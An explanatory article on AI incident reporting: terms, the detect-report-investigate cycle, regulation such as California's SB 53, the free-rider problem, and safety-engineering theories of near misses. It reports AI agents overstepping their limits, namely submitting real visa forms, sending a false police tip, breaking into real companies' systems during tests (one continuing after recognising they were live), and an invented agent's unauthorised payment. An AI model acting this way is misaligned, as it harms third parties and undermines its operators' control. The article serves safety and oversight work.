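# Incident reporting for AI safety: what it is for and how it is organised

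## What an AI incident report is

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or went outside the limits its operator had set. It goes to someone who can act on it, such as a colleague, the company that built the system, a person harmed in the event or a government office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals among the industries that already run reporting systems. Incident reporting is much newer in AI, and people still disagree about what should count as an incident.

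In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to check its website before each update. An engineer tells the agent to test the payment form. The agent fills in the form with a working company card, and 40 dollars moves from the shop's account to a supplier's. The bank reverses the payment within an hour.

The shop's bookkeeper is the first to notice a charge on the statement that nobody ordered. The bookkeeper asks the engineer, who stops the agent and tells the manager responsible for security. The manager tells the supplier and the firm whose model the agent runs on, since other customers may have the same trouble. The engineer records the time, the exact instruction, the model version, each step in the agent's log, the amount, how the bookkeeper spotted the charge, and what nobody knows yet, such as whether it had happened before. The shop then takes the working card away from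 the test agent and checks the last three months of statements for similar payments.

An incident involving forty dollars is worth reporting even if the money was returned by lunchtime, because the amount on the form only happened to be small and the next form might be for $40,000.

### Terms

The firm that trained the model is its developer. The shop is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI model in a product or service. One company can be both, as when a developer runs its own agents on its own code. It is still unclear what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, lists their responsibilities among the matters for future work.

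An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, with limited supervision. A system that fills in and submits a payment form is acting as an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to fill it in. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering medical questions or testing a shop's website. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

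An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but easily could have. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident if left alone. In the shop, the working card within the agent's reach was a hazard, and it may have been there for months. If the engineer had glanced at the screen and stopped the agent after it typed in the card number but before it pressed the button, that would have been a near miss. The event became an incident when the money left the shop.

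Sources disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts near misses under "hazard", along with everything else that could plausibly lead to harm. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and reserve "hazard" for the underlying condition. Anyone comparing two collections of incidents needs to know which convention each one follows, because the same events could yield very different totals.

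The OECD defines harm broadly, to include injury (physical or psychological), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as damage to property. On that reading, the 40 dollar payment is an incident, unless its reversal within the hour means that nobody was harmed, which would make it a hazard.

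US federal guidance avoids that puzzle by not requiring harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term for advanced AI in federal documents of late 2026.) Under the guidance, a control incident is any significant "uninstructed" action by which an agent breaks or weakens the limits its operator set, or the operator's oversight. The limit may be implicit, so it doesn't matter that the shop's engineer never said "don't spend real money". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal had hidden an order on the web page and the agent had obeyed it, the agencies would not treat the payment as primarily a control incident,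 though the shop would have just as much reason to report it.

The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example of what an agent might do in a control incident. They do not say whether 40 dollars is "significant", and they leave severity scores to future work. Statutes set different thresholds of their own.

### The cycle

The work has five steps: detect, report, investigate, correct and share. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two events that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. They show how the steps fit together and how far apart in time they can be. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form. By the end of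 August the department had received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, the first in May, and it processed none. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

An incident must be detected before anything else can be done about it. The model sent the Philadelphia tip in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only days.

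Reporting an incident usually means sending several reports to different people. NIST, NSA and CISA treat telling affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three separate practices. The contents of each report depend on who receives it. The shop's supplier needs to know that a payment will disappear from its account, while the model's developer needs the log. In the visa case and several similar ones, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency whose website was involved.

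Investigating an incident means working out what the system did and why. Finding out what it did depends largely on having kept good logs. Finding out why is harder, because it is difficult to trace an AI system's visible behaviour back to its causes, as Turri (2026) observes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*. The shop can see that the agent used the card, but it may struggle to find out why the agent did so this time and not on the previous ten runs.

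Correction requires more than stopping the agent. The federal agencies ask organisations to verify and strengthen their containment before agents resume work. Anthropic changed how it evaluates models after the visa applications and the police tip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Sharing an incident report lets people who were not involved learn from it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, including the submission of a sensitive form on a real website. It omits the names of the organisations concerned and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly because this information could point to weaknesses in their systems. Brundage and colleagues describe another obstacle to sharing in *Toward Trustworthy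 AI Development* (2020), one of the early proposals collected in Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues' survey of writing on AI incident reporting. The organisation that shares an incident suffers the harm, mostly bad publicity, while everyone else benefits.

In practice the steps repeat. For example, an investigator who has learned what to look for may return to detection by searching old logs for more cases.

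### Neighbouring practices

People often use "incident reporting" loosely to mean any communication of bad news about AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for NIST's workshop that May, distinguishes it from information sharing and incident response, which are commonly confused with it. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

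The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It goes in many directions and doesn't need an event to prompt it. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting starts from a particular event that meets set criteria, and the information goes one way, typically from a company to an authority within a fixed time. If the shop's engineer mentioned at a trade meeting that test agents tend to pick up stored card details, that would be information sharing, whereas the written account of the 40 dollars is an incident report.

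The Forum defines an incident report as a formal notice to a government body, which is narrower than it needs to be. The bookkeeper's question to the engineer was also a report, and without it the shop would have had nothing to send anyone. In a longer brief under the same title, the Frontier Model Forum also argues that near misses and minor events mostly belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers would produce so many trivial reports that serious cases would be hard to find. The worry is reasonable, though it comes from companies that would have to file many of the reports. The federal agencies invite accounts of near misses as well as incidents, but those reports are also voluntary, so their position does not really conflict with the Forum's.

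Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. In the shop, this meant stopping the agent and getting the money back, which took less than an hour. Reporting is a separate task, and a company can do either one well without doing the other. The Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report creates any ability to respond.

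Software vulnerability disclosure is an older practice in which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the vendor privately, so that the vendor can fix it before attackers exploit it. The flaw may never have hurt anyone, whereas an incident report describes something that happened. The two practices also tend to catch different problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI vendors' disclosure policies with 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that affected those vendors. The policies concentrate on technical matters such as data leaks, model theft and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). The incident types closest to the policies' security categories made up 29 per cent of the incidents, privacy breaches another 11 per cent, and discrimination and toxic content 26 per cent. A company that relied on its vulnerability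 programme to learn of problems would therefore miss many of them.

The same distinction applies in security work generally. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. NIST, NSA and CISA describe a control incident as one in which the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent gets into someone else's system without being told to. The shop's payment was only a control incident, because nobody attacked anything.

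Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing that an organisation is hiding or ignoring, by someone who usually works there and may lose their job over it. Suppose the shop's manager had told the engineer to delete the log, and the engineer had written to a regulator instead. The facts about the 40 dollars would be the same, but the engineer would now be exposing a cover-up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes whistleblower programmes as valuable for uncovering breaches of other rules. Routine reporting does this badly when the organisation that files the reports is also breaking the rules.

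The difference between an incident report and a whistleblower disclosure can affect whether the sender is legally protected. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblower protection tends to depend on whether the disclosure concerns an appropriate topic and follows the established procedure. An engineer who thinks of the message as an ordinary incident report may meet neither condition. Engineers and whistleblowers could still share a channel. Turri proposes a de-identified one, which removes anything that would show who filed a report.

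### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before releasing them, and good testing prevents many incidents. It cannot prevent all of them, partly because the models are so general. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether the next customer will be a hospital, a bank or a teenager, and cannot test every setting in advance. Shevlane and colleagues point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that users find new applications and new ways of prompting a model, and that the model may end up working among other AI systems whose behaviour also changes. Wei and Heim add that some abilities may be discovered only after release.

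Tests also miss some failures simply because they are rare. If a model goes badly wrong once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 99 per cent chance of showing no failures, while a million tasks after release would produce about ten. People will see those failures, quite possibly ten people at ten different companies, and unless they report what they saw, each will assume it was a one-off.

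The risk grows with the length of the task. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of overstepping its limits at each step, and the steps are independent, a task of 20 steps goes wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and a task of 2,000 steps about 18 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but a short test is clearly weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a long task. People also supervise long tasks less closely. Someone who approves every step will see the card number go into the form, but someone who comes back the next morning will read in a summary that the payment form works. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they advise those organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them.

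Testing can also cause incidents. The visa applications resulted from a test in which a practice page failed to load and the model had access to a live government website.

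## What the reports are for: regulators, developers and the public

Besides the supplier and the model's developer, a regulator and the shop's customers might want to read the shop's account of the 40 dollar payment. The regulator would want to know whether other shops are losing money and whether anyone broke a rule. Someone who had bought shoes on the site that week would want to know whether to check their bank statement. One reporting system can't easily serve all of these readers, mainly because the shop knows that some of them can punish it.

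### Regulators

Governments want incident reports to give them early warning. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK department in charge of AI policy had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. It wanted the department to learn of new kinds of harm through a reporting process rather than from the news. According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the think tank also wanted the government to coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate their causes, and use the findings in official risk assessments.

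A similar complaint was still fair two years later. Several jurisdictions had reporting requirements by then, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the public had learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' announcements and the companies that AI agents had broken into.

Regulators also want grounds for enforcement. A duty to report can change how companies behave before they are investigated. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption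 key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

Third, reports provide evidence for rules that nobody yet knows how to write. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, tries to ease this dilemma by producing evidence now. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

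The evidence dilemma had already shaped Californian politics. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safeguards in place before releasing a model and to have outside auditors check them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) recounts that Newsom stressed the dilemma but also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a different approach that starts with structured transparency and leaves heavier regulation until there is evidence to base it on.

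This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma as long as the evidence arrives, and so far it may not be arriving. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) examined the year's "breakouts", in which AI agents left their test environments and got into other people's systems, and concluded that none had clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in SB 53 or in the similar New York and Illinois laws. Legislators had to choose that definition before they had the evidence, so they faced a smaller version of the same dilemma. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

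The evidence also comes from a narrow set of companies. SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report incidents, so the shop, as a deployer, does not have to. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes a related criticism of New York's RAISE Act. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that put a model to use.

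### Developers

A developer wants to hear about faults so that it can fix them, but people often won't report them to it directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product, in which 81 per cent told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. If AI follows the same pattern, most people harmed by an agent will complain to the business they dealt with, and the developer will learn of the harm only if that business passes the complaint on.

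The developer then uses the reports in its risk assessment, a list of the ways a system could cause harm (failure modes), with the estimated likelihood and severity of each and the safeguards against it. The developer bases these estimates on tests and judgement before release, and can correct them afterwards using the reports.

Suppose the developer of the shop's model assumed that an agent would make a payment nobody ordered once in a million tasks, at an average cost of 500 dollars. Its customers run two million tasks a month, so it expects two such payments and a loss of 1,000 dollars. Instead, 12 customers each report one in a single month. If the payments are independent and the assumption was right, the chance of 12 or more is less than one in 700,000, so the developer should drop the assumption. Twelve reports imply a rate of six per million tasks, which is a minimum because some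 customers never notice the payment and others don't report it. If only a quarter of the affected customers report it, there were 48 payments and the monthly loss is 24,000 dollars.

For this calculation, the developer needed the number of tasks and some idea of how many incidents go unreported, as well as the reports themselves. Without those, a month with few reports might mean that the agents behaved well or that the reporting form was hard to find.

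A single report can be useful without such counting if it reveals a failure mode that was missing from the list. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, though Anthropic had evidently assumed it was sealed off.

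The old runs also undermined the assumption that a model will stop once it sees that its target is real. The news site CyberScoop reported that one model recognised that the systems were live and carried on, another noticed signs of the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and only the newest stopped. A risk assessment that relied on victims to raise the alarm would also have been wrong, because two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them.

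A report can lead a developer to pause an activity, patch a fault or add a stricter safeguard. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. Patching is often harder in AI than in ordinary software because, as Wei and Heim observe, AI safety failures are probabilistic and difficult to remove from the model itself. A developer may therefore have to leave the model as it is and restrict what it can access, as the shop did when it took the working card away from its agent.

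Reports can also change a developer's policies for deciding how much protection a model needs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer that revises its safety levels after learning of a new capability or risk. In California, outsiders should be able to see some of these revisions. Large frontier developers there must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

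### The free-rider problem

Anthropic found the hole in its own testing because a rival had owned up to an embarrassing failure. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* confirms that the OpenAI incident triggered the review. OpenAI took the bad publicity and Anthropic got the lesson for nothing. (Anthropic then published its own findings, from which others could learn in turn.)

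This is a free-rider problem, because every company would like to read the others' reports but would rather not file its own. According to Kolt and colleagues, a developer that reports an incident may give away commercial secrets, damage its reputation or expose itself to lawsuits, with no assurance that its competitors will take the same risks.

Good intentions may not be enough to get companies to report incidents. Suppose six companies each have one incident to report. A company that files a report loses 3 units through staff time and bad press, while each of the other five gains 1 unit. If all six file, each loses 3 and gains 5, for a net gain of 2. But whatever the others do, a company is 3 units better off if it doesn't file. If all six reason this way, none of them files, and they learn nothing from each other's incidents.

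Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, a company that stays out now gets nothing, while one that joins gains 5 units from others' reports and loses 3 by sharing its own. The rule makes joining worthwhile but gives companies much less reason to be candid. If a company has a second incident and would lose 30 units by admitting it, it can report only the first and remain a member. A voluntary scheme with this rule will therefore tend to collect the reports that do companies the least harm. Reciprocity also gives companies no reason to contribute if the reports become public, since those that contribute nothing can still read them.

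Kolt and colleagues propose other remedies. Developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith, although someone would have to judge good faith without knowing what a company had left out. The scheme could also de-identify a report before passing it to other companies, so that filing would do the developer less harm. They concede that readers may sometimes guess the developer's name from the evaluations described. This will often be easy because there are so few frontier developers.

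Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information, but that November the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. In May 2026 the Forum wrote that the first year of sharing had brought concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, but its brief gives no example or figure. The agreement does limit the risk to firms that share information, because recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations.

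The US federal railway regulator set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, modelled on a successful one in aviation. But Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. When few companies take part, a scheme has few reports to share, so other companies have little reason to join.

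Voluntary schemes may therefore suit near misses and minor events, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, but the reporting of severe incidents has to be compulsory. Even then, some actors may avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act itself gives them a reason to, and recommend shared infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. Rivals may also learn nothing from a mandatory report, even a prompt one. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents with the rest of the industry.

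Countries can free-ride on one another in the same way. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot to share the lessons of serious incidents across companies and countries (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

### The public

People outside the industry want to hear about an incident while they can still do something about it. Fischer and Presta describe two cases in which the news came too late. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took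 nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

According to Fischer and Presta, most of the attacks reported in 2026 exposed no personal data, so the delays may have done little damage. But a patient who reads about a breach at a health insurer cannot know whether it exposed personal data until someone discloses it.

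Someone who has suffered harm will also want redress. A report can show that an AI system was involved and whose it was, which is otherwise hard to find out, but it doesn't give the person a right to compensation. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems. The main US law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and it is unclear who counts as the attacker when an AI agent acted by itself. SB 53 does not close this gap, because it creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, according to a California State Senate press release from the bill's author.

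The public also has an interest in some basis for trust. SB 53's preamble states that access to information about frontier AI would benefit public trust. Yet the statute, in AGORA's copy, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will instead produce a yearly summary, starting in January 2027, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which company had the most incidents. Members of the public can also send reports to the office, but the statute says only that it "may" review them, whereas it "shall" review developers' reports.

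### How the purpose settles the design

No system can give all these readers what they want, so its designers have to decide whom it is mainly for. Wei and Heim offer a framework for this decision. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and described the systems along seven dimensions. The table below applies these dimensions to two invented systems for reporting AI incidents, one built for learning and one for enforcement.

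| Dimension | Options | Confidential learning system | Public enforcement system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Prevent the next incident | Hold someone responsible for the last one |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Engineers and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies and the people they harmed, to a regulator |
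| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety | Whatever the law forbids |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | All of them | Serious harm |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names removed before sharing | Company named; victims and employees may stay anonymous |
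| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Lessons go to others in the industry | Audit, penalty and public disclosure |

Most design choices for a reporting system follow from its goal. A system meant for learning needs many reports, and serious harm is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none, so a learning system that accepted only reports of serious harm would lose nearly all the incidents it could learn from. But often the only person who knows about a near miss is the one who nearly caused the harm. A government can hardly compel reports of events it has no way of discovering, so this reporting has to be voluntary. People are more likely to report if the recipient cannot fine them and removes their names before sharing the report.

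Reports used for enforcement have to name the company, because a regulator cannot fine an unnamed one and would struggle to follow up an anonymous report that lacks essential details. Reporting also has to be mandatory, since the companies with the most to hide would not volunteer. The threshold for reporting has to be high enough that the regulator can investigate the reports it receives, and clear enough that a company can tell when it has broken the rule.

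The report of the shop's 40 dollar payment belongs in the learning system, which might send other shops a short warning about test agents and stored cards. A regulator would have no use for it. If the agent had instead charged 10,000 customers, a de-identified warning would not help them, because they would need to know the shop's name.

Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and their cases are all American, so their review is better evidence of what industries do than of what works best.

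### Learning against accountability

In theory one system could serve both goals, but Wei and Heim found that few are designed to, because the goals often require conflicting features. If a voluntary scheme sends its reports to an agency that issues fines, it will stop receiving them. Hoefer describes the same conflict in the content of reports. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers need this information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show what the company knew and when.

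Firms that expect their incident records to be used in court may deliberately keep fewer of them, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. If they do, even their own engineers lose the information.

Wei and Heim therefore suggest that pursuing both goals could require separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for learning and a citizens' channel that can lead to an audit by a regulator. Aviation already separates its channels this way. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. Another argument for separation is that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad, while an agency that doesn't regulate has less reason to avoid them.

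Separate reporting systems create more paperwork. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate others. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mixed system, and Wei and Heim credit them with the idea of a single reporting standard for government, industry and non-profit organisations. An organisation could then write one account of an incident and send it to more than one place.

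A more serious worry is that a company might file a confidential report and treat the matter as closed. The rules can prevent this by requiring mandatory reports even when a confidential one has been filed, and by letting the regulator prove its case from the company's logs. With those two conditions, separate systems look like the better choice for AI.

SB 53 is a compromise. In the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, the attorney general would have both run the reporting mechanism and enforced the law. The enacted version sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties only for violations of the act. A developer can therefore be penalised for hiding an incident, but not simply for having had one.

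That should encourage candour, but only up to a point. The act also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and an honest incident report may show that a developer did not. The office may share the report with other state agencies and the federal government.

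## What safety engineering says about learning from small failures

It is better to learn from an accident that nearly happened than from one that did, because less harm is done. But a near miss is useful only if it has the same causes as a serious accident, or at least exposes the same weaknesses. Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about how often that is true.

### Heinrich's triangle

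H. W. Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, which kept plenty of accident records but, he thought, hardly any information about causes. *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929) gives the example of a worker who takes the guard off a lathe against instructions and gets hurt. The insurer would record an injury from the gears of a lathe, which helped it set premiums but did little to help an engineer prevent the next injury. Heinrich wanted to keep the cause (here, the worker disregarding an instruction), the accident and the injury separate.

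In the 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Heinrich counted almost any injury that needed more than first aid as major, so the ratio is not an estimate of deaths. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, and many have concluded that reducing the number of small accidents will reduce the number of serious ones in proportion.

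Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, argues that the ratio has no sound basis. Nobody can check the data, because even the co-author of a later edition had only Heinrich's earlier books to work from. Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents also changed between editions. In the first they all had the same cause, in the second they were "similar", and in the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. The fourth edition, 28 years after the first, gave the size of the study as over 5,000 cases. For the ratio to hold, about 4,500 of those must have been accidents that hurt nobody, but few firms kept records of such accidents. One ratio also can't fit every kind of accident, since a builder who falls through a hole in the tenth floor does not have a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

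Manuele also cites American insurance figures for 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and those above $50,000 about a fifth as much. The cost of a claim is only a rough measure of how badly someone was hurt, but serious injuries clearly did not fall as much as minor ones.

Manuele accepts that small, frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a powerful source of energy, such as a moving vehicle or a live electrical contact. For the online shop, the equivalent is a working payment card. The shop learns little about its risk of losing money if the agent misspells customers' names 300 times, but it should worry if the agent enters a working card number even once.

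### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason offered a better justification for studying near misses, one that does not depend on a fixed ratio. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes a hazardous system as having several layers of defence, such as alarms, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in all the layers line up.

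Reason attributes the holes to two causes. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. Latent conditions are more useful to know about, because an organisation can find and correct them before anything happens. In the shop, the working card in the test set-up was a latent condition.

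On this view, a near miss reveals some of the holes in the defences without causing harm. Reason calls such events "free lessons", and wants investigators to ask how and why the defences failed rather than who blundered. Staff will report them only if they trust the organisation to tell honest mistakes from blameworthy ones, which Reason calls a just culture.

Suppose the shop has to leave a working card within the agent's reach, and relies on three safeguards to prevent a payment:

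- The agent should recognise a real card and stop. It fails to do so in 1 run in 10.
- A monitoring program reads the agent's log and halts the run if it finds a card number. It fails 1 time in 20.
- An employee reads the log before releasing the day's payments, and misses the problem 1 time in 50.

If the safeguards are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't make the others more likely to fail, all three fail together in 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 of runs, or once in 10,000. The first two fail together once in 200 runs, or 50 times in 10,000. The employee catches 49 of those and misses one, so the shop has about 49 near misses for each accident. It will probably have several near misses before it loses any money, and each one shows that the first two safeguards failed and only the employee stopped the payment.

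### When one fault disables two safeguards

The monitoring program and the employee both depend on the log, so these safeguards are not independent. Suppose the log records nothing in 1 run in 100. The program then finds no card number and the employee has nothing to read. In 10,000 runs this happens 100 times, leaving the agent as the only safeguard, and in 10 of those runs the agent also fails and an accident occurs. Together with the roughly one accident from independent failures, that makes about 11.

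| In 10,000 runs | Safeguards independent | Log fails in 1 run in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses caught by the employee | 49 | 48 or 49 |
| Accidents | 1 | 11 |
| Runs in which the agent stopped itself but both other safeguards would have failed | 9 | 99 |

A manager who watches only the near misses will see no change, although accidents are now eleven times as common. The sign of the change is in the last row, but anyone reviewing the logs is unlikely to look there, because nothing happened in those runs and their empty logs look much the same as those from a quiet day. To find it, the shop would have to check that all its safeguards are working even when it does not need them.

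Improving a safeguard can make the near misses even more misleading. If the shop buys a better monitoring program that fails only 1 time in 40, near misses halve to about 24. Accidents fall only from 11 to about 10.5, because the new program reads the same log. Manuele quotes a 2004 DNV bulletin that describes a similar pattern in industry, where companies that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but their rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly.

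*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example of a shared fault. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs in every engine. Backups protect against random failures, but not against failures with a common cause like this one.

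Shared faults can be hard to find in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributes such surprises to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* calls a system complex if its parts can interact in ways its designers did not expect, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand how it fails even if they cannot stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

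The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 resulted from four small failures. Three of them had happened before, and according to Perrow the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. A complete file of earlier incidents would therefore have included three of the four failures, but not their combined effect. Perrow concludes that accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous systems.

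Perrow's argument does not rule out near-miss reporting, because he thinks most accidents are not of this kind. The 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, for example, involved large, avoidable mistakes, and the plant had suffered a similar leak the year before. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal if conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby had been different. Near misses like these are good warnings even if nobody can predict every interaction.

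The usual reply to Perrow is that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Reason points to air traffic control, nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, where staff expect errors and look for general lessons in each one. Dulac and colleagues answer that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. They add that the people in these organisations understand their technology almost completely, which no AI developer can claim. But they still find Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can remove a hazard or simplify a design instead of adding more backups, as the shop did when it took the card away.

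### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An accident can also happen without any part failing. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes one at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a warning of low oil in a gearbox. The warning happened to come just after a catalyst was added to the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Anyone looking for broken parts would have found only the gearbox warning, which was not the problem.

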